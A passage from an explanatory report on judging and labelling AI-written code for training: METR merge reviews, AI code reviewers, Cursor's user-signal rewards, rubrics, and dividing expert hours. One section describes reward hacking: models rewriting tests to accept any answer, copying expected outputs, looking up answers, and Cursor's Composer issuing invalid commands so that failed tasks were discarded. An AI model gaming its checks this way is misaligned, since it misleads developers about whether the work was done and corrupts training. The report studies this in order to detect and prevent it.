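- **Core functionality.** The change did not properly fix the problem, even though it had passed the tests.

Failures of core functionality accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor but also had more functional failures that the tests missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on earlier models mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker.

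Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The merge rate appeared to improve more slowly than the test score, but this difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only the leading model at each date.

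The maintainers also worked without the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request. METR told them the changes had passed a grader built from tests, and asked them to ignore missing tests. Without the usual checks, they may have missed some broken code or rejected changes because they couldn't confirm that the code worked.

The opposite error, rejecting valid code, was rare in METR's study. Maintainers checked some of the failed changes for 27 tasks and found that tests had wrongly rejected a change in only one task. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests far more often, but it examined tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's 27 tasks were not a random sample either.

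### Why merge records are a poor substitute

In ordinary projects, maintainers accept AI-written changes much more often than METR's reviewers did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* estimates that a pull request has an 84.3% chance of being merged if Claude wrote it and 73.5% if OpenAI's Codex did. People choose which tasks to give these agents and can ask for corrections before the final decision.

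An AI developer could collect millions of merge decisions at almost no cost, but they depend on more than the quality of the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 717 AI-written pull requests by hand and concludes that merge decisions reflect both the agent's ability and the project's way of working. METR's blind reviews avoid much of this problem, but they cost far more per label.

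### An objection that no ordinary test would raise

Maintainers sometimes object to code that behaves exactly as requested. Cognition worked with maintainers to turn their standards into a benchmark, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe. One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that handles every warning a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code like this:

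```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
std::cerr << "Second line of the warning\n";
```

Both lines currently appear on the screen, so a test of the output passes. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line will go there, but the second will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a reason to fail the whole solution.

The benchmark's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some of their standards became tests or limits on which files a model may change, and an AI grader checks others, such as readability. On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% in June 2026, the highest of any model tested. Lu and colleagues report that the benchmark gives 81% fewer wrong verdicts than SWE-Bench Pro. Automatic checks can therefore enforce some expert standards, but only after an expert has identified them.

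### Faults that running the code reveals

A hypothetical function for splitting a bill shows where tests have the advantage:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    return [round(total / people, 2)] * people
```

Short, sensible-looking code for splitting a bill can lose money to rounding. If three people split $100, each pays $33.33 and one cent goes missing. A reviewer has to think of this case, while a test that tries many amounts and adds up the shares finds it immediately. Tests can also show that a change has broken a distant part of the project that the reviewer had no reason to open.

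A machine can also check the tests that an AI model writes. FrontierCode runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. If they pass, they can't detect the problem the model was supposed to fix. A reviewer might miss this when reading a long file of neatly named tests.

People who accept AI-written changes often have little warning that a change will need fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged AI pull requests and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of later needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI changes. At the time of merging, the changes that would need a fix looked almost the same as the rest. The study doesn't show that better tests would have caught the faults, since many of the changes had presumably passed their projects' existing tests.

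Machine checks are also more consistent than people. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. In the November 2026 experiment, an AI reviewer repeated 20 of its reviews and never changed its verdict, although with so few repeats the true rate of reversals could be as high as 16%. Consistency also has a drawback in training, because a weak test repeats its mistakes.

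AI reviewers also read code that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the code behind a paper. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

### How AI reviewers compare with experts

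OpenAI deliberately built a code reviewer that reports fewer problems than it could. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. They therefore put precision, the share of comments that are correct, ahead of recall, which is another name for the detection rate. They describe the value of a comment as:

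value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves a programmer an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right then saves 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 14 minutes.

False alarms matter less when an AI reviewer grades code for training, because no programmer has to read them. OpenAI wants these graders to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they reject some sound code. An AI reviewer that programmers like may therefore be too lenient for training.

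OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Across OpenAI's own work, 52.7% of comments lead to a change. These response rates are only a rough guide to precision, since an author can ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one.

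Giving GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and letting it run code helped it find more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues also tested a later reviewer on human-confirmed problems that an earlier reviewer had found. It caught a larger share of the problems in human-written code than of those in code by Codex, which is a concern for anyone using such a reviewer to label AI-written code. The test also leaves out bugs that the earlier reviewer missed.

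*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports precision and detection rates for several AI reviewers, including its own, on a benchmark of pull requests with known problems.

| AI reviewer | Known problems found | Comments that matched a known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% |
| Codex | 5% | 28% |
| OpenCodeReview with various models | 12–20% | 25–38% |

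None of them found even 30% of the problems. Their precision may be higher than measured, because a comment about a real problem counts as wrong if the problem isn't on the list.

For training labels, an accept-or-reject verdict is often more relevant than a list of comments. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested such verdicts on 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stronger tests and a recheck of every label. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three levels of effort, with access to the project and the ability to run code, but no internet access.

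Claude Opus 5.5 did best at high effort, where it accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones. Each review took less than a minute and cost about $0.12. At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, accepted 51% of the wrong changes at high effort and rejected 11% of the correct ones, for less than a cent per review.

If one incoming change in six is wrong, the best of these reviewers raises purity from 83% to 91%. Its error rates are close to those of the hypothetical human reviewer in the earlier calculations, who cost $2,800 in Marlin fees for each defect removed when 80% of programs were sound. An AI reviewer with Opus's error rates would need about nine reviews to remove one defect, at a total cost of $1.10. Nobody gave the 90 Django changes to human experts, who might have done better, but they would have to do much better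 to justify their higher price.

The 45% may exaggerate how often Opus was wrong. The stronger tests partly reflect the official fix. In a separate check of the 55 wrong changes, Opus 5.5 itself judged that for 32 of them the problem report did not require the tested behaviour. Opus also recalled many of the official fixes from its training. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes in reviews where this recall seemed to decide the verdict, and 46% in the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that harder changes could explain this difference.

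AI reviewers also focus on different things than human reviewers do. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) sorted 2,000 AI reviews by theme and compared them with human reviews. Security made up 2.0% of the AI reviews and 19.1% of the human ones, and the share for correctness was 42.6% lower in the AI reviews. The AI wrote far more about best practices and code design. The human figure for security is far above the roughly 1% in the Chromium study, so the gap between AI and human reviewers may be smaller elsewhere. When the AI did comment on security or correctness, engineers acted on its comments about as often as on human ones.

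The gap between human and AI reviewers is widest where no clear rule separates right from wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined changes to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that experts confirmed as valid. Three AI reviewers, each with access to the whole project, raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. People often pointed out that something was missing, while the AI reviewers commented more on formatting. The figures would probably be higher for ordinary bugs, because these files are mostly prose and the scoring required the AI to raise the same concern in the same direction.

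In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 32% of developers attributed incorrect AI review comments to the AI lacking unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% to it lacking code or documents outside the pull request. A maintainer knows much of this, but a labelling contractor new to the codebase may know no more of it than the AI.

Open-source developers seem to find AI review comments less useful than human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 review conversations and reports that projects adopted only 16.6% of the AI's code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

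### What users keep and discard

Cursor, an AI code editor, trains its models on its users' decisions. One of these models, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its average reward is:

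0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor can release a new version and collect enough data for the next training step within two hours, while a company that buys expert labels may wait weeks for them.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number accepted stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which may also explain part of the rise in acceptance at Tencent.

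Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes rewards based on signs such as whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. In a comparison with an earlier version, edits stayed in place 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The signal is so noisy that training needs very large batches. Users also respond within about an hour, which is too soon to discover a security flaw or a function that will be hard to change later.

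### Passing the check without doing the task

A model trained to pass an automatic check may find a way to pass it without completing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. The reward depended only on whether the test passed, but the researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic was right.

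Only two of eight models learned to cheat when the researchers trained them directly with this reward. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. Two of the models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, cheated in more than 96% of cases in the final evaluation. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test to accept any answer. A Llama model of similar size hardly cheated.

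A developer can block this trick by preventing the model from editing the test. But Khalifa and colleagues found that the habit carried over to ordinary programming exercises, where a model can cheat by copying the expected answers from the visible tests into its program. Agents can also look up the answer, as some did at Microsoft AI. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, caught other agents looking up answers in newer versions of a project.

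Other automatic signals have the same weakness. According to Jackson and colleagues, a model can split code into needlessly small functions to improve its score from a tool that measures complexity. Composer learned to exploit user signals. Cursor originally discarded examples containing an invalid command, so Composer issued invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards to correct both behaviours.

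Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests AI agents on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, including some that don't involve code. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates show that a capable model doesn't have to cheat often, but they don't show whether human labels, better automatic checks or something else kept them low.

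An expert would have recognised the cheating in the *Countdown-Code* training data, since a test that accepts every answer is obviously wrong to anyone who reads it. About 190 of the 15,599 solutions involved cheating, so a reviewer who read 100 solutions chosen at random would have had a 70% chance of seeing at least one example.

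## How can a limited amount of expert time improve more data?

Expert time improves the most data when the developer reuses each judgement on many programs. The most promising way to do this for code is to have experts write or correct the tests and rubrics that grade a model's attempts. A developer can also train a model to imitate the experts' labels, or send experts only the cases where automatic graders give unclear results. Both approaches can save a lot of work, but they can miss new or widely shared mistakes. Giving reviewers an AI's suggestions did not save them time in either of two experiments.

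### Training a model to imitate the labels

To train a model that turns a code reviewer's comment into a change to the code, Meta needed good examples of comments paired with changes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes how about seven contractors spent 14 weeks judging such pairs, bringing the total to 18,000. If they worked full time, each label took about 15 minutes. A small model trained on 7,500 of the labels then added another 46,000 examples in less than a day.

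On 700 other pairs, the small model agreed with the human label 79% of the time, and 88% of the pairs it accepted were good. At that rate, about 5,500 of the 46,000 new examples would be bad. A larger model fine-tuned on the combined set reproduced the programmer's own change 68% of the time, compared with 63% for a version trained on 2,900 human-labelled pairs. The combined set also had about 15,000 more human labels, and the later model could process more of the surrounding code, so the machine-made labels may explain only part of the gain.

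Meta's small model judged the same kind of data it had trained on, but the risk is greater when the code comes from a new model or a different kind of task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, measured this risk with about 150,000 records of the coding agent OpenHands working for users. They could determine code survival, meaning how much of the agent's code remained in the final version, for only 4% of the records. They trained a scoring model to predict both survival and 24 features that another AI model had marked in the records, mostly warning signs such as skipped tests or a frustrated user.

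The researchers then used the scoring model to pick the best of eight attempts at a task from SWE-bench Verified. They counted only tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed.

| How the attempt was chosen | Successful picks |
|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| By a model trained only on benchmark tasks | 45.6% |
| By a model trained on code survival | 63.6% |
| By a model trained on code survival and warning signs | 73.8% |

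The model trained only on benchmark tasks was also no better than chance at predicting what happened to users' code. The version trained on code survival did 7.0 points better than chance when choosing from four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 8.1 points worse than chance with Claude Opus 4.5. The version also trained on the warning signs did slightly better than chance with both Claude models.

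Fine-tuning on attempts selected by the scoring model did not help much. It raised a coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.6% to 47.8%. Fine-tuning the original model on the same number of records whose code had actually survived raised the score to 50.4%. These gains are 6 and 19 tasks out of 500, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the results suggest that predicted labels are a poor replacement for real ones.

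The choice of reward model matters in reinforcement learning too. The *CodeScaler* reward model, trained on problems with verified solutions, beat test-based rewards, but two other reward models that the researchers tried did not. A developer can check a reward model by having experts label a small random sample of each new code model's output and seeing whether the reward model's scores still agree with the labels.

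### Sending experts the doubtful cases

If an AI grader is usually right, experts can spend their time on the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a way of finding them:

1. GPT-4o compares every pair of answers and labels one as better.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and look for pairs where its scores conflict with the label.
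3. If the conflict is very strong, the method reverses the label automatically. If it is weaker, a person decides.
4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more influence, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable. They then repeat the process.

On a dataset of general conversations, human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. This gain was about 16 times that from the same number of human labels on randomly chosen examples. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

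The test was probably easier than these figures suggest, because RLTHF had to match labels that another reward model had partly changed, rather than the original human opinions. The researchers took existing labels from public datasets instead of collecting new judgements. They trained a reward model on those labels, reversed the 20% to 25% that it disagreed with, and treated the result as correct.

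Labelling 6% of a dataset can also be a lot of work. The conversation dataset has 161,000 pairs, so 6% is nearly 10,000 labels. For code, at an hour per label, that many would take nearly 10,000 hours.

Experts may get more from a smaller number of cases by improving the instructions that AI graders follow. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), He, Zhou and colleagues had six models from different companies sort tutors' remarks into 30 categories. Two education experts each spent 2.8 hours labelling 60 remarks on which the models disagreed and explaining their choices. A language model then used the explanations to rewrite the instructions. The six models' combined accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.9%, compared with 57.8% for instructions that the experts had refined over six months.

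Accuracy rose to as much as 60.5% when the experts answered general questions about the disagreements, but hardly improved when they checked and edited instructions that an AI had proposed. The experts had already spent six months on the project, so 2.8 hours would probably not be enough for newcomers. The study also had no comparison group of randomly chosen remarks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing cases where the models disagreed.

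Neither study involved code. With code, a developer can also look for conflicts between an AI grader and the tests. But reviewing a doubtful program takes much longer than reading a tutor's remark, and generating a replacement costs almost nothing. It may be cheaper to discard doubtful programs than to pay experts to pick out the good ones, although this could remove unusual but correct solutions. Expert review makes more sense if the experts' reasons lead to better tests or instructions.

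Mistakes that all the models make are a bigger problem, because they cause no disagreement and never reach an expert. In the tutoring study, the labels were often wrong even for the ten categories on which the models disagreed least. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a small example from code. A function called `interpolate_rate` used the wrong method to estimate values between known points. An AI reviewer examined it five times, each time questioning whether the data was sorted and declaring the function correct. The right method depended on a convention that neither the code nor the instructions mentioned.

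A system that looks for disagreement would have passed this function, because all five verdicts were the same. Adding different models helps only somewhat, since they often make the same mistakes. To find shared errors, the developer needs experts to check a random sample of the programs that every grader accepted.

### Tests, rubrics and tasks that experts write once

Experts can help grade more programs by writing tests than by reviewing programs one at a time, because a test can grade every attempt at a task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, by researchers at Surge AI, describes training a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks built by experts. Each task lists its requirements separately, and hidden checks cover each one. The reward is the share of these checks that the program passes, so passing 3 of 12 earns 0.25. A program that breaks a protected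 feature earns zero, even if it passes every check.

Partial credit makes difficult tasks more useful for training. The model attempted each task eight times and learned by comparing the results. If only complete success earned a reward and each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding, all eight attempts would fail 43% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from the task.

One pass through the tasks, with about 13,800 attempts, raised the model's score from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, where models add new features to existing projects. The model also improved on the other four benchmarks the researchers tried.

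This is good evidence that a fairly small set of expert-built tasks can improve a strong model. It doesn't show that experts had to build the tasks, because the researchers compared the trained model with the original, not with a copy trained on machine-made tasks. Surge also sells such tasks, so it has an interest in the result.

Rubrics can cover requirements that are hard to test. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs, based on the bug report and the official fix. One engineer corrected each draft and another confirmed the changes. Gemini then used each rubric to judge other fixes for the same bug.

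The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting unnecessary demands, such as extra tests, extra comments or a close resemblance to the official fix. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with the consensus of three engineers on 115 fixes that had passed a test, of which 44 were valid.

| | With draft rubrics | With corrected rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Valid fixes accepted | 29 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
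| Invalid fixes accepted | About 19 of 71 | 22 of 71 |
| Share of accepted fixes that were valid | 60% | 65% |

The corrections prevented many unfair rejections, but Gemini also accepted slightly more invalid fixes. More than a third of the fixes it accepted were still wrong, so an expert's corrections don't make the grader reliable enough to use alone. The engineers had initially disagreed about 14 of the 22 invalid fixes Gemini accepted, so many of these mistakes were on difficult cases.

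The researchers then had Gemini apply the 50 rubrics to 504 fixes that had passed the tests, and it rejected 219. That is about ten verdicts per rubric, and the developer can reuse the rubrics on later attempts. Shi and colleagues have not yet measured whether correcting a rubric takes less time than judging the fixes directly.

Expert-written graders also need checking. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks written by engineers who know the codebases. It gives partial credit for incomplete work and no credit for changes that a maintainer should never merge. Its developers have not yet had an independent judge recheck a sample of the results, though they plan to.

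AI may eventually write good rubrics without much expert help. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the data company Handshake that drafts several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates good answers from bad, and improves it. Its scores were 9% closer to those from expert-written rubrics than the best competing method's were. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that automatically written rubrics for health questions were still worse than those written by people. Neither study shows how well the methods work on code.

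### Starting from an AI's suggestions

Tufano and colleagues found no time savings when programmers started from an AI review that pointed out likely problems. Programmers took an average of 42 minutes to review a program alone and 56 minutes when they started from ChatGPT's review. The difference was not statistically significant, with only 24 reviews in each group. Reviewers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had reported.

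A third group received a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI. These reviewers typically kept the whole list but still took 57 minutes on average, because they had to understand and check each comment. Even a perfect AI reviewer might therefore improve the labels without making them quicker to produce.

The typical reviewer in this experiment found half of the planted problems with or without ChatGPT, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates the result for those problems when it concludes that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. However, assisted reviewers concentrated on the places ChatGPT had flagged.

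Meta also found that AI suggestions can slow reviewers down. In a randomised trial, Maddila and colleagues showed reviewers AI-written fixes for their comments, and reviews took over 5% longer because the reviewers stopped to check the fixes. When Meta showed the fixes only to the code's author, the delay disappeared.

The safest approach to labelling is probably for experts to record their own findings before they see the AI's, an order that Tufano and colleagues suggested but did not test. This takes extra time, but comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. Suppose an expert finds 10 defects and an AI finds 8, with 4 in common. The AI found 4 of the expert's 10, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the defects, there are 20 in total, of which the two together found 14 and missed 6. The true number is higher if the expert and the AI tend to miss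 the same defects.

### Checking the reviewers

A developer can mix programs known to be sound and programs with planted bugs into a reviewer's normal work, then measure how often the reviewer accepts each kind. The developer can use these rates to calculate how much weight to give the reviewer's verdicts. If the reviewer accepts a share *s* of sound programs and a share *f* of defective ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a program is sound by *s*/*f*. A rejection multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*).

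| Reviewer | Sound programs accepted | Defective programs accepted | Effect of an approval on the odds | Effect of a rejection on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 95% | 50% | Multiplied by 1.9 | Divided by 10 |
| Careful | 95% | 20% | Multiplied by 4.75 | Divided by 16 |

If 80% of programs are sound, the odds that a given program is sound are 4 to 1 before review. Suppose two typical reviewers approve it and a careful one rejects it. The odds become 4 × 1.9 × 1.9 / 16, or about 0.9, which is a probability of 47%. A majority vote would have accepted the program. This calculation, like the earlier formulas, assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently.

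Measuring each reviewer accurately takes a lot of time. If a reviewer finds 10 of 20 planted bugs, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. At an hour per program, even that test takes half a working week. A short test can identify very poor reviewers, but small differences in the weights given to the others would mostly reflect luck. The results also apply only to the kinds of bugs the developer planted, and reviewers may learn to recognise them.

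Giving a reviewer the same item twice shows whether they are consistent, but only if the instructions stay the same. Shi and colleagues had three engineers judge the same 52 fixes twice, once using their own rubric and once using a colleague's. Each engineer's two sets of verdicts agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49. A developer who changed the guidelines between rounds could mistake such disagreement for carelessness.

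Better instructions may help more than better ways of weighting labels. When the three engineers each used their own rubric, their agreement (kappa) was 0.31. Three new engineers who shared carefully prepared rubrics reached 0.66. He, Zhou and colleagues tried eight ways of combining their six models' labels, including some that estimate each labeller's reliability, and the choice made little difference once the instructions were good.

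### Dividing 1,000 expert hours

Suppose a developer has 1,000 expert hours for the hypothetical training run described earlier, in which a model makes 160 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks. Tests and an AI grader will score the attempts, and experts can examine output from an early version of the model. One reasonable plan, assuming an hour per review and five hours to improve the tests for a task, would be:

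| Work | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of programs that the graders accepted | 300 | 240 verdicts on real output and 60 on planted bugs |
| Programs on which the tests and the AI grader disagree | 200 | 200 verdicts with reasons, for improving the grader's instructions |
| Writing and checking tests | 500 | Better tests for 100 tasks, which will grade 16,000 attempts |

The random checks estimate how many defects the automatic graders miss. Suppose 10% of the accepted programs are defective and experts find half of them. Suppose also that each rejection has to include an input on which the program fails, which prevents false rejects. The experts would then find about 12 defective programs among the 240 real ones, or 5%. Dividing by the 50% detection rate measured with the planted bugs gives an estimate of 10%, though the true figure could be from about 4% to 16%. That is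 too imprecise to detect a small change but good enough to reveal a serious problem.

Experts find defects faster when they check programs on which the tests and the AI grader disagree. If half of those programs are defective, experts would find about 50 defects in 200 hours, five times as many per hour as in the random checks. A developer who spent all 1,000 hours this way would find about 250 defects but would learn nothing about the mistakes that the tests and the AI grader share.

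Test writing gets half of the hours because the tests grade 32 attempts for each hour spent writing them. Five hours per task may be optimistic. Cognition's benchmark took 40 hours or more per task, and at that rate 500 hours would cover only about 12 tasks. The tests for those tasks would still grade nearly four attempts per expert hour, compared with one attempt per hour for direct review.

The developer should start with the random checks, because they show what the new tests need to catch. If several of the first hundred programs have the same fault, such as a crash on an empty list, one more rule for the AI grader might catch it across all 10,000 tasks. If the experts find almost nothing, and the planted bugs show that they are looking carefully, most of the remaining random-check hours can go to writing tests.
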